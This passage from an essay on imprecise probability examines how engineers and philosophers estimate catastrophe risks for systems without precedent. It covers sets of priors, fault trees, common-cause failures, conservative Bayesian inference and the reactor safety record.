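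In Walley's model for repeated trials, each member of the committee reasons as if they had seen s imaginary runs before the real ones. The members disagree about what share t of the imaginary runs failed. After n real runs with k failures, a member's credence in a failure on the next run is

(k + s × t) / (n + s)

where t can be any number between 0 and 1. Take s = 2. Before the first run, the credences range from 0 to 1. After 1,000 runs without a failure, they range from 0 to 2/1002, or about one in 500. The uniform prior is the member with t = 1/2. If the machine fails once in 1,000 runs, the range is 1/1002 to 3/1002. So the lower end stays at zero until there is a failure, which reflects the lack of a lower limit in the data. The upper end still depends on the choice of s. With s = 10, it would be about one in 100.

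Benétreau-Dupin agrees with Norton that a single uniform prior confuses ignorance with improbability, but he thinks a set of priors avoids this. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true. A uniform prior gives each claim 1/3 and its negation 2/3, so it treats every claim as probably false. A set of priors can be pictured as a committee of three people, each of whom gives 0.9 to a different claim and 0.05 to each of the other two. The members don't unanimously rate any claim as more probable than another, or as less probable than its negation. Yet each member has an ordinary prior and can learn from evidence.

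Norton objects that ignorance is maintaining no beliefs, not "the maintaining of all possible beliefs at once". Benétreau-Dupin replies that the person holds only the beliefs that the members share, which seems a good answer. Norton also objects, more technically, that all three members assign a higher probability to "the first or second claim is true" than to "the first claim is true", while complete ignorance in his sense would give both the same value. Benétreau-Dupin suggests we could say one claim is better supported than another only if its lowest probability is above the other's highest. The ranges here overlap (0.10 to 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.90), so neither claim would be better supported. He admits that this standard is too demanding for most purposes, and he would rather give up Norton's condition than the ability to learn.

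In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton accepts that Walley's lower probability of 0 and upper probability of 1 for every open claim express ignorance just as his own value I does. But he objects to presenting such ranges as part of a universal logic, because for some systems nobody can define probabilities for the outcomes at all, so there are no priors from which to form a set.

Sets of priors can also block some suspiciously strong conclusions. In one version of the "doomsday argument", someone who is the r-th human ever born tries to infer the total number of humans, N, who will ever live. They assume that every place in the order of births is equally probable and that the prior for N is proportional to 1/N. The posterior density is then r/N², so the probability that more than 10 × r people will ever live is only 1/10. Benétreau-Dupin shows that a suitable infinite set of priors yields no prediction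 about N, because for any proposed limit, the set contains priors that put most of their probability beyond it. But for the same reason, such a set may also block conclusions that good evidence supports.

### Sets that never learn, and sets that learn backwards

The set of all possible priors is the extreme case. It includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to the machine's chance of failure being 30%, and a similar prior for every other value. No record of successes and failures will change these priors, so the probability of failure on the next run still ranges from 0 to 1 after a million runs.

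Removing the priors that express complete certainty would not solve the problem. Suppose that s in Walley's model can be any positive number. A prior with s = 1,000,000 and t = 1/2 still gives a credence of almost 50% in a failure after 1,000 successes. However many runs there are, the set will contain a prior with s large enough to keep that credence near 50%. The range in Walley's model narrows only because all the priors have the same small s. Benétreau-Dupin notes that statisticians therefore prefer "near-ignorance", with sets that exclude priors that respond so little to evidence. Near-ignorance makes learning possible, but somebody has to decide which priors to exclude.

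Evidence can also widen a range of credences, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the engineer's credence that the machine has a hidden flaw ranges from 10% to 90%. A colleague tosses a fair coin, looks at the result and at a sealed inspection report, and tells her only whether the two "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and there is a flaw, or it landed tails and there is none. Before she hears the answer, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. If the answer is yes, her credence in heads becomes equal to her credence in the flaw, so it ranges from 10% to 90%. If the answer is no, it becomes one minus her credence in the flaw, which gives the same range. She therefore knows in advance that either answer will make her opinion about the coin much vaguer.

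This looks like a serious defect, since evidence ought to help. One defense is that the answer connects the coin to something she knows little about. In Lewis's terms, the answer is inadmissible evidence about the coin, so she should no longer simply match her credence to the chance. That explains why her credence may change, but the change has an awkward practical consequence. Suppose she can pay $40 for a bet that pays $100 on heads, and that she judges bets by their lowest expected value. Before she hears the answer, the bet is worth $10 to her. After either answer, its lowest expected value is −$30 and she refuses it, so she would pay to avoid hearing the answer.

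### Why a neutral start cannot lead anywhere

Norton spent a long time looking for a calculus that starts from complete neutrality and still learns from evidence. Norton now argues that there is none, and he presents this as a result about every calculus of inductive support, whether it uses probabilities or not. He states two conditions that such a calculus ought to meet:

- The strengths of support depend only on the logical relations between claims. If they depended on anything else, someone would have to supply information about what supports what from outside the calculus.
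- The strengths settle down as people describe the possibilities in more and more detail. Eventually, further details should make hardly any difference.

His example is an art thief who is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. The police learn that the thief is in a port on the East Coast, which rules out Pittsburgh. The other three cities have the same logical relations to the evidence, so a probabilistic calculus of this kind gives each of them 1/3. If the police then list ten possible hideouts in each city, each city still has 1/3. But if a corrupt officer divided the Boston hideouts into 1,000, the support for Boston would rise to 1,000/1,020, or 98%. Dividing the New York hideouts instead would have the same effect for New York. Since the hideouts can always be divided further, the strengths of support never reach stable values.

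The police could stop the officer by declaring a certain list detailed enough, but they would need a reason to prefer that list, and the logical relations don't provide one. The only calculus that meets both conditions gives every claim the same strength in the limit, apart from differences due to their logical relations, so we can't use it to learn anything from evidence of this kind. Norton admits that the proof is rather simple. It is important because it applies to so many calculi.

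Walley's model starts with a range of 0 to 1 and learns, and dividing the possibilities doesn't affect it. If the engineer distinguishes fifty kinds of failure, the range for a failure of any kind after 1,000 successful runs is still 0 to 2/1002. But the model isn't a counterexample, because it violates the condition about logical relations. It assumes that the runs are alike, so that earlier ones are evidence about later ones, and that s is small. Neither assumption is a matter of logic. If the runs are alike, a fact about the machine warrants the first assumption, as Norton's material theory requires. No such fact warrants the choice of s, which is a decision about how quickly to learn.

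A subjective Bayesian also escapes Norton's result by adding a personal prior from outside. The result therefore leaves room for Bayesians who admit that their priors contain opinions or background knowledge, but it refutes the idea that a cleverly chosen prior could express pure ignorance, so that conclusions would depend only on the evidence.

### Deciding with a set of priors

Benétreau-Dupin lists five rules for making decisions with a set of priors but does not compare them. Two of them lead to very different attitudes to risk. The cautious rule (Γ-minimax) requires choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. The permissive rule (E-admissibility) allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set.

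Suppose that the engineer's machine has completed its 1,000 runs, and that she uses Walley's range of 0 to 2/1002 for the next one. A successful run earns $1 million, and a failure costs $999 million. She could also install an emergency shutdown system. With the system, a successful run would earn only $600,000, but a failure would cost $199.4 million. The expected values at the two ends of her range are:

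| Option | If the probability of failure is 0 | If it is 2/1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine off | $0 | $0 |
| Run it as it is | $1,000,000 | −$996,000 |
| Run it with the shutdown system | $600,000 | about $201,000 |

Under the cautious rule, she should install the system, because its lowest expected value is higher than that of either other option. Under the permissive rule, she may install the system or run the machine as it is, because running it as it is has the highest expected value if the probability of failure is below 1/2000. Neither rule permits leaving the machine off. With a single uniform prior, installing the system has the highest expected value, while with the Jeffreys prior, installing it and running the machine as it is have almost exactly the same expected value.

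The cautious rule gives her definite advice, but the advice depends on the most pessimistic prior in the set. If she used s = 10 instead of s = 2, the upper end of the range would be about 1/100, and under the rule she would leave the machine off. If the set contained all priors, the rule would forbid any run on which a failure would cost money, however long the record of success. Engineers who use conservative Bayesian inference similarly look for the most pessimistic prior that their knowledge allows.

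The permissive rule has the opposite fault, because it would never require the engineer to install the shutdown system before the first failure. As long as the machine has never failed, the set contains priors that make the risk as close to zero as one likes. Under some of these priors, running the machine without the system is the best option even if a failure would cost a trillion dollars. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, the choice between the two rules affects the decision more than the evidence from the thousand runs does.

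## When partial causal knowledge justifies a prior

Engineers usually know more about a new machine than a uniform prior implies. They designed it, tested many of its parts and thought about how it might fail. This gives them a partial causal model, an account of how a system works and fails that covers only some of its parts and failure paths. Whether such a model can justify a prior depends on what, if anything, is wrong with the argument that no prior is justified.

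### From the dome to unknown machines

The argument extends Norton's reasoning about the dome to machines that nobody fully understands:

1. Evidence gives a hypothesis a probability only where facts about the domain warrant the use of probabilities.
2. For a machine with no precedent, nobody knows of any such facts.
3. So nobody is justified in giving the machine a prior probability of catastrophe.

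This argument has a gap, because on Norton's theory an inference can be good even if nobody knows the fact that warrants it. People can also rely on a supposed fact that is false. Norton gives the example of George Stoney, who suggested in 1871 that the separate lines in hydrogen's spectrum come from vibrations in its molecules, like the harmonics of a violin string. The lines actually come from quantum jumps, so his analogy had no warrant, though he could not have known that. Likewise, an engineer who treats a new machine as similar to an older one cannot know whether the analogy is warranted until somebody tests the similarity.

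To close the gap, the argument needs the further premise that people should not use a prior unless they can identify the facts that warrant it. This seems a fair demand on anyone who tells a government what the evidence supports, but it is less fair to someone who just has to decide whether to switch the machine on.

The claim that nobody knows any relevant facts is more doubtful. Norton forbids adding to the dome's physics because the dome's description is complete. An engineer who studies a machine's valves is filling in a description that is incomplete. Norton also writes that strong facts authorise a single probability, while weaker ones authorise only a set of probabilities or upper and lower bounds. The question is therefore how much an engineer must know about the causes of failure before she can defend a number or a narrow range.

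### How a roulette wheel makes the prior almost irrelevant

A roulette wheel is a best case for estimating a probability from a causal model. The speed of the spin practically determines the colour at which the wheel stops, but we can work out the probability of red without knowing much about the speeds.

Poincaré (1912), in *Calcul des probabilités*, proves this for a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Let f be the probability density of the total angle through which the wheel turns. We don't know f, but suppose that its slope never exceeds some number M. Each sector has a width of ε, and the wheel never turns through more than an angle A. Across a red sector and the black one next to it, f can change by at most 2Mε, so the probabilities of stopping in these two sectors differ by at most 2Mε². There are A/(2ε) such pairs, so in total

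|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ M × A × ε

Suppose the wheel has 36 sectors and turns up to 20 times, and f rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at 10 turns, then falls the same way. The slope is 0.01 per turn squared, so the difference is at most 0.01 × 20 × 1/36, or about 0.006. The probability of red is therefore between 49.7% and 50.3%. Many other smooth curves would give almost the same result, and narrower sectors would bring the probability closer to one half.

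Poincaré adds that if we knew nothing about f, we could calculate nothing. The function in the method of arbitrary functions is therefore not completely arbitrary. For example, if a machine always spun the wheel between 10 and 10.1 times, the density would have a slope of about 400, and the limit on the difference would be far above 1, which excludes nothing.

The philosopher Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, separates the wheel's contribution from the croupier's. The wheel must be "microconstant", meaning that within any small range of speeds, the same proportion, which he calls the strike ratio, leads to red. The croupier's speeds must be "macroperiodic", meaning that they are distributed nearly evenly over any such range. If both conditions hold, the probability of red is close to the strike ratio. If a third of the sectors were red, that probability would be close to a third.

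The mathematician Eberhard Hopf pointed out that the condition on the speeds becomes weaker as the wheel spins faster, because the colours alternate over ever smaller differences in speed. In the limit, any distribution with a density satisfies the condition. Strevens replies that croupiers spin wheels at ordinary speeds, so the limit can't explain how real wheels behave. He concludes that the method "almost works", since it still needs some information about the speeds, which he takes from their frequencies in actual long series of spins. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow instead takes this information from reasonable initial credences, which is closer to what a Bayesian would want.

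Even a wheel can fail the condition on the dynamics. Strevens notes that a wheel that wobbles on its axis may well not be microconstant. Similarly, Thorp (1984) says in *The Mathematics of Gambling* that roulette is unbeatable only if the wheel is mechanically perfect enough for the ball to have an equal chance of landing in each pocket.

Many systems are much further from meeting the condition. Suppose that a bridge collapses under any load above 100 tonnes and holds under any smaller one. The two outcomes have only one boundary between them, so they don't alternate as red and black do. If the heaviest load of the year has a normal distribution with a mean of 70 tonnes, the probability of collapse is about 0.135% with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes and about 2.3% with a standard deviation of 15. Both distributions are smooth, but one gives a risk about 17 times as high as the other.

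Safety engineers usually want their machines to resemble the bridge, because small differences in how somebody starts a machine should not determine whether it explodes. The better they succeed, the less they can learn about the probability of failure from the dynamics alone. Strevens's account also requires long series of trials on systems of the same type, which don't exist for a new kind of machine. Engineers therefore need another basis for their probabilities, usually what they know about the machine's parts.

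### Event trees and fault trees

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst answers them by listing scenarios and giving each a likelihood and a measure of damage. Two kinds of diagram help with this when the plant is complicated.

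An event tree works forwards from a disturbance. Suppose that a reactor's main cooling stops about once in ten years. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either one can cool the reactor alone. If neither starts, the operators can still connect a hose, but they fail to do so in time in one case out of ten. Each safeguard forms a branching point, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path. If both pumps fail in one emergency out of a million, the frequency of an accident along the worst path is

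0.1 per year × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.00000001 per year

or once in 100 million years. Each probability in this chain must be conditional on what has already gone wrong. If a flood stopped both pumps, it may also have blocked the way to the hose. Kaplan (1982), in *Matrix Theory Formalism for Event Tree Analysis*, treats an event tree as a table that gives the likelihood of passing from each entry state of the plant to each exit state.

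A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. For example, the failure "neither pump starts" occurs if pump A fails *and* pump B fails. Pump A fails if its motor breaks, *or* its valve sticks, *or* it has no electricity. If these three faults have probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001 per demand (each time the pump has to start), the analyst can add them to get 0.001 for the pump, because the faults are rare and joined by "or". This agrees with a record of one failure in 1,000 demands. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures joined by "and", but only if the failures are independent.

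### Pumps that fail together

If the pumps are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But if both get their electricity from the same supply, its failure stops both at once. A tenth of each pump's failures then have a common cause, and the probability becomes

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the first figure, although each pump still fails once in 1,000 demands. The frequency of the accident in the event tree rises to once in a million years. Adding a third pump of the same type would reduce the risk to one in a billion if all three were independent, but if they share the electricity supply, it would hardly reduce the risk at all.

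An analyst who knows about the shared supply can put it in the fault tree. Other common causes are harder to foresee, such as a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both pumps. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes the 1996 explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket to code left over from the older Ariane 4. The rocket's main and backup guidance units both ran this code, so they failed in the same way within a fraction of a second of each other.

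Analysts often allow for unknown common causes by assuming that a certain share of failures affects all the similar parts at once. The estimated probability that both pumps fail is almost proportional to this share. If the share is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate is about one in 90,000 demands, and if it is 20%, about one in 5,000. Records of single pumps contain no information about the share. Analysts would have to test the pumps together about 30,000 times without a double failure to show, at the usual 95% level, that the probability of a double failure is below one in 10,000.

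### Five conditions for a justified prior

The pump calculation works only if several things are true of the pumps and the plant. For a system built from parts, they suggest five conditions under which a causal model justifies a prior for a failure of the whole:

- The parts have failure records.
- Engineers know how far the failures of different parts depend on one another.
- The list of failure paths is complete, or there is a limit on the probability of everything it leaves out.
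- The system will operate under the same conditions in which engineers collected the records.
- The result barely changes when one varies the choices that the evidence leaves open.

**Failure records.** The prior matters a lot when a record has no failures, as with the engineer's 1,000 successful runs, but much less when it has many. If a pump has failed 50 times in 50,000 demands, the uniform prior gives a credence of 0.00102 in a failure on the next demand, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.00101. When a plant's record is short, Kaplan and Garrick estimate how often its turbine trips (shuts itself down) by forming a prior from general knowledge of the design and the experience of similar plants, then updating it with the plant's own record. For example, a prior of two trips a year might carry as much weight as five years of observation. If the plant has had one trip in two years, the estimate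 becomes (10 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 1.6 trips a year. This prior is based on frequencies, but someone has to decide which plants are similar and how much weight to give them.

**Dependence between parts.** As the pumps show, good records of every part are not enough without knowing how the parts' failures are related. This condition is especially demanding for systems with several layers of protection, because very low estimates usually come from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. If six safeguards each fail one time in ten and are independent, they all fail together one time in a million. If a single cause defeats all six once in 1,000 demands, the risk is at least a thousand times higher.

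**Completeness.** Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic of an American reactor safety study who worries about scenarios nobody has thought of. They recommend adding a category of "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency by Bayes' theorem. Their evidence is that no such scenario has occurred, since the analysts would have listed any that had.

This at least forces the analyst to give a figure for the omissions, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because analysts name each unforeseen accident and move it to the list, which always leaves the "other" category with a clean record. It would be better to count how often past accidents followed paths that were not on anyone's list at the time. Even if we accept the clean record, 500 years of operation without an unlisted accident show only that the frequency of such accidents is probably below about 0.6% a year. If the listed scenarios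 add up to one in a million per year, it would take about three million years without an unlisted accident to show that the omissions are no more frequent.

Kaplan and Garrick also argue that incompleteness can't be a reason against building reactors, because analyses of the alternatives are incomplete too. All these analyses are incomplete, but not equally, because people have usually had more opportunity to be surprised by an old technology than by a new one.

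**Operating conditions.** Failure records, like the record of snowy winters, support predictions only while the conditions that produced them last. Strevens imagines a nation that has had 200 presidents, 20 of them called James. Nobody would conclude that if there had been more presidents, a tenth of them would probably have been called James, because no stable process produced that frequency. A stable process usually does produce failure records, but it may be stable only within limits. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in the Java programming language that people used for nine years before somebody discovered that it failed on very large lists. Its record on shorter lists was evidence of how it would perform on similar lists, but not on very large ones.

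**Sensitivity to open choices.** The roulette wheel meets this condition so well that we don't need records of past spins, only some assurance that the speeds are smoothly distributed. The bridge fails it, since two smooth distributions of loads gave risks of 0.1% and 2.3%. How much variation is acceptable depends on the decision. If a repair is worthwhile whenever the risk is at least one in 1,000, it is worthwhile under both distributions, and the city doesn't have to choose between them. If the threshold is 1%, the city does have to choose, because the repair is worthwhile under only one of them.

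When all five conditions hold, Norton and most Bayesians should agree on roughly the same number, Norton because the facts warrant it and the Bayesians because reasonable priors lead to it. When some of the conditions fail, the facts may still warrant a range. If the common-cause share is somewhere between 1% and 20%, the probability that both pumps fail is between one in 90,000 and one in 5,000, and no single figure in that range is better supported than another.

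Kaplan and Garrick would still ask for a single probability distribution. When data are insufficient, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." But they assume as an axiom that of any two meaningful statements, one is more likely than the other or both are equally likely. The engineer lacked such a complete ranking when she compared bets on her machine with bets on an urn. They also share Jaynes's objective Bayesianism, which is plausible for turbine trips, where the records dominate, but much less plausible for the "other" category.

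One might object that few real estimates meet the five conditions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about advanced AI with those that engineers gave before the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, so the two cases differ in degree. The paper argues that when a choice is unavoidable, we must rely on imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement.

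Each of the five conditions is a matter of degree, but the differences can be very large. Fifty pump failures determine an estimate to within about 30%, while expert judgement about a machine that has never run might leave a range of several powers of ten. A rough number can still be better than none, and someone who has to use one can do so without pretending it is as well supported as the pump estimate.

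### Using only the part of a prior that one can defend

An engineer who can't defend a complete prior may be able to defend part of one. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other specialists in software reliability developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains the procedure. The engineer specifies only the features of the prior that the evidence supports, considers every prior with those features, and reports the result least favourable to the system.

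Littlewood, Bishop and their colleagues published a simple calculation of this kind. Suppose that an assessor is confident to degree 1 − x that a system's chance of failure per demand is no more than y, and can say nothing else. In the worst case, the chance is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system is certain to fail if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

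(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

An assessor can claim a risk of one in 1,000 if they are 99.91% confident that the chance is at most one in 10,000. If they are only 99% confident, the worst-case risk is more than one in 100, however small that upper limit is, because the remaining 1% of doubt can contribute one in 100 by itself.

The doubt matters less once the system has a record of running without failure. Suppose the engineer is 90% confident that her machine's chance of failure is at most one in 100,000 per run. Before any runs, the worst-case probability of failure on the next one is about one in 10. After 1,000 independent runs without failure, it is about one in 20,000. The record rules out a machine that always fails, so the least favourable prior now assigns the remaining 10% to a failure chance of about one in 950. A much higher chance would make the record too improbable, while a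 much lower one would add less to the probability of failure on the next run. If she is only 50% confident in her claim, the worst case after the same record is about one in 3,500.

These figures are lower than the one in 1,002 that the uniform prior gave for the same record, because they also draw on her knowledge of the design. Further successes would lower them by less and less. The worst case can never fall below one in 100,000, because her judgement doesn't rule out a chance of exactly that size.

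She can make stronger predictions if she can defend some confidence that the machine has no relevant fault. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculates worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure. In a simple version of the problem, an assessor is 90% confident that a program is free of faults, and the program has completed some number of independent runs successfully. The probability that it will successfully complete the same number again is at least about 97%, however large that number is. If the assessor is only 50% confident, the probability is at least about 83%.

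Conservative Bayesian inference does not provide a source for the 90%. The figure could be based on earlier programs that the same team wrote by the same methods, if most of them proved free of faults. A machine with no precedent may have no such record, and then Norton's demand for a warranting fact applies to the 90%. But the method requires a warrant for only one judgement instead of a whole curve, and anyone who disagrees with that judgement can see how changing it affects the result.

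The result is also a limit rather than a best estimate. Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that a decision maker's preferences should affect only decisions about how to manage risk, not estimates of it. A government that compared a worst-case figure for a reactor with a best estimate for a dam would be biased in favour of the dam. It can avoid this bias by using the same method for both, or by using the worst-case figure only to check whether the reactor is safe enough.

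### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very low estimate raises another difficulty, because the analysis that produced it may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report supplies the probability of X on the assumption that A is true. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

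Suppose that the report gives a risk of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), that its argument has a one in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance of being flawed, and that the risk if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

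A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues answer that such a small estimate has little room to fall. Even if the catastrophe were impossible whenever the argument is flawed, the total risk would fall by only a thousandth, whereas it can rise a thousandfold or more. The same correction would hardly matter for a risk of 10%.

Retraction rates give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found a retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000 for biomedical papers. The study's statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction rates probably underestimate how often papers have serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. But a reactor safety report may be checked much more than a typical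 biomedical paper, so it's unclear how well the rate applies to such reports.

Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculations separately:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

A fault tree that omits a failure path is an inadequate model, even if every number in it is right. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units while another required metric ones. If the theory and the calculations each have a 99.9% chance of being right and the model has a 99% chance, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2%, mostly due to the model. For comparison, Ord and colleagues report that hospital staff make dosing errors about 1–2% of the times they give patients drugs.

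The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. The flaw could be a misplaced decimal point, a missing failure path or a mistaken theory of physics, and these may have completely different consequences. Replacing the assumed one in 1,000 with one in a million makes the total risk about two in a billion, while replacing it with one in ten makes the total one in 10,000. No model supports any of these estimates of that risk, because they apply when the model has failed. The estimate doesn't meet the conditions for a justified prior, because there is no failure record to base it on and the total changes almost in proportion to it.

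Norton could therefore accept the formula, which follows from the probability calculus, and still deny that anyone has warranted numbers to put into it. A Bayesian can reply that the formula is useful even with crude numbers, because it shows that the report's one in a billion is not a credible estimate of the total risk. Anyone defending that figure would have to claim that the product of the two unknown numbers is well below one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the risk given a flaw were one in 1,000, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁷, and few people would claim that much certainty for any argument.

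A second safety argument can lower the total risk estimate if it does not share the first argument's weaknesses. Suppose that each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that either one, if sound, shows that the risk is one in a billion. If their flaws are independent, the probability that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But arguments, like pumps, can fail from a common cause. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, because both rely on the same theory or data, the probability that both are flawed is about one in 10,000, and the total risk is about one in ten million. A second team that starts from a different theory would lower the estimate much more than one that repeats the first team's analysis more carefully.

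## How risk estimates for reactors, the Space Shuttle and colliders fared

Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle have operated long enough for us to compare early estimates of their risk with what happened. Particle colliders have no record of disasters, so physicists derived a limit on the risk from the survival of the Moon and the stars.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In an early estimate from 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year by assuming that three subsystems would each fail independently once in a hundred years (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

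The first thorough attempt was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, or WASH-1400, by a team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Hanauer, an official who had agreed to the project: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The team used event trees and fault trees, with failure records from nuclear and other industries where these existed and engineering judgement where they didn't. It estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The team considered its results accurate to within a factor of five, or between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

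The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but couldn't tell whether the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were sure only that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The data were sparse, and the team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. It had also examined just two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, many of which lacked a safety feature that greatly reduced one of the calculated risks. On the other hand, it didn't allow for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant.

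The panel's harshest criticism concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the rods are independent, the probability is 10⁻¹². If all the rods fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, it is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of the two figures:

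√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times the estimate the procedure gave, and nothing about control rods favours one kind of average over the other. The panel recommended that analysts with so little data give only upper and lower limits, which is close to Norton's view that weak facts justify only bounds.

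The panel did accept expert opinion about individual steps in an accident if the experts had experience of similar events. It compared their judgements to racetrack odds, which agree closely with race results in the long run. But handicappers see the results of many races, while nobody had experience of a reactor's pressure vessel failing.

Some panel members thought that any accident sequences the study had missed would multiply the total risk by a small factor at most. But Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex plant well enough to show that the probability of a core melt was much lower than the limit set by experience.

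In March 1979, six months after the review, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One accident was not enough to show that the 1975 figure was wrong. According to the review, American and foreign experience with light-water reactors, the type in question, came to 659 reactor-years. The chance of at least one core melt over that many reactor-years would be about 3% at the study's central estimate and 15% at the upper end of its range.

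Industry analysts defended the study against the suggestion that it might be too optimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. But it also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a milder conclusion by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". The critics and defenders therefore agreed much more about the uncertainty than about the probability.

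### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight accidents in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years, roughly ten times the 1975 estimate.

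The accident count depends on definitions. Raju excludes experimental reactors and works from another list that contains 25 instances of core damage. Ha-Duong and Journé found no authoritative and comprehensive public record of accidents, so they had to reconstruct one from the literature for *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014).

If the true rate were the central estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.76 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, and the chance of eight or more would be about one in 700,000. Counting Fukushima as one event, because a single tsunami caused all three accidents there, reduces the total from eight to six. The chance of six or more is about one in 7,000 at the central estimate but 19% at the upper end of the study's range. The worldwide record is therefore very hard to reconcile with the central estimate,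 but not with the upper end of the range. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Rasmussen's team, which studied American light-water reactors, because the reactors at Saint-Laurent and Chernobyl had very different designs.

Raju's main targets are the much lower figures that manufacturers give for newer designs. The French company Areva claimed that its EPR would suffer core damage once in 1.4 million reactor-years, and the American company Westinghouse claimed once in 2 million for its AP1000. Raju starts with a uniform prior over the accident rate λ and assumes that accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate. After n accidents in T reactor-years, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior density

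P(λ | n) = T × (λT)ⁿ × exp(−λT) / n!

The probability that λ is no higher than Areva's figure is then about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ if Fukushima counts as one accident.

Readers don't have to share Raju's uniform prior to reach nearly the same conclusion. Six accidents are about 70 trillion times more probable at a rate of one in 2,500 than at Areva's rate, so only a prior that very strongly favored Areva's rate could outweigh the evidence.

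The assumption of independence is less secure. Raju prefers to count the three Fukushima accidents separately, because all three reactors contributed to the total operating time. That justifies counting them separately when calculating an average rate, but not when treating accidents as independent. He notes that the tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would have been about one in 100 billion.

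*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies another reason the usual calculations underestimate risk. Analysts assume that the share of disturbances that lead to core damage equals the long-run probability that the protective systems are unavailable. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, disturbances are more common while those systems are out of service.

### Whether old accidents count against new reactors

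None of the eight accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000. A manufacturer could therefore object that old and new reactors don't belong in the same reference class, so the accident record is irrelevant to its product.

Raju replies with a model in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The probability that Areva's figure is high enough rises, but only to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻¹¹ if Fukushima counts as one accident. This result depends heavily on his assumption that safety has improved by a factor of 50 at most since the early commercial reactors. Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the average rate in the record. Under his limit on improvement, it could be right only if the earliest reactors had an accident rate below one in 28,000 reactor-years, which the early accidents make very hard to believe. A model of gradual improvement also can't represent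 a new design that is suddenly much safer.

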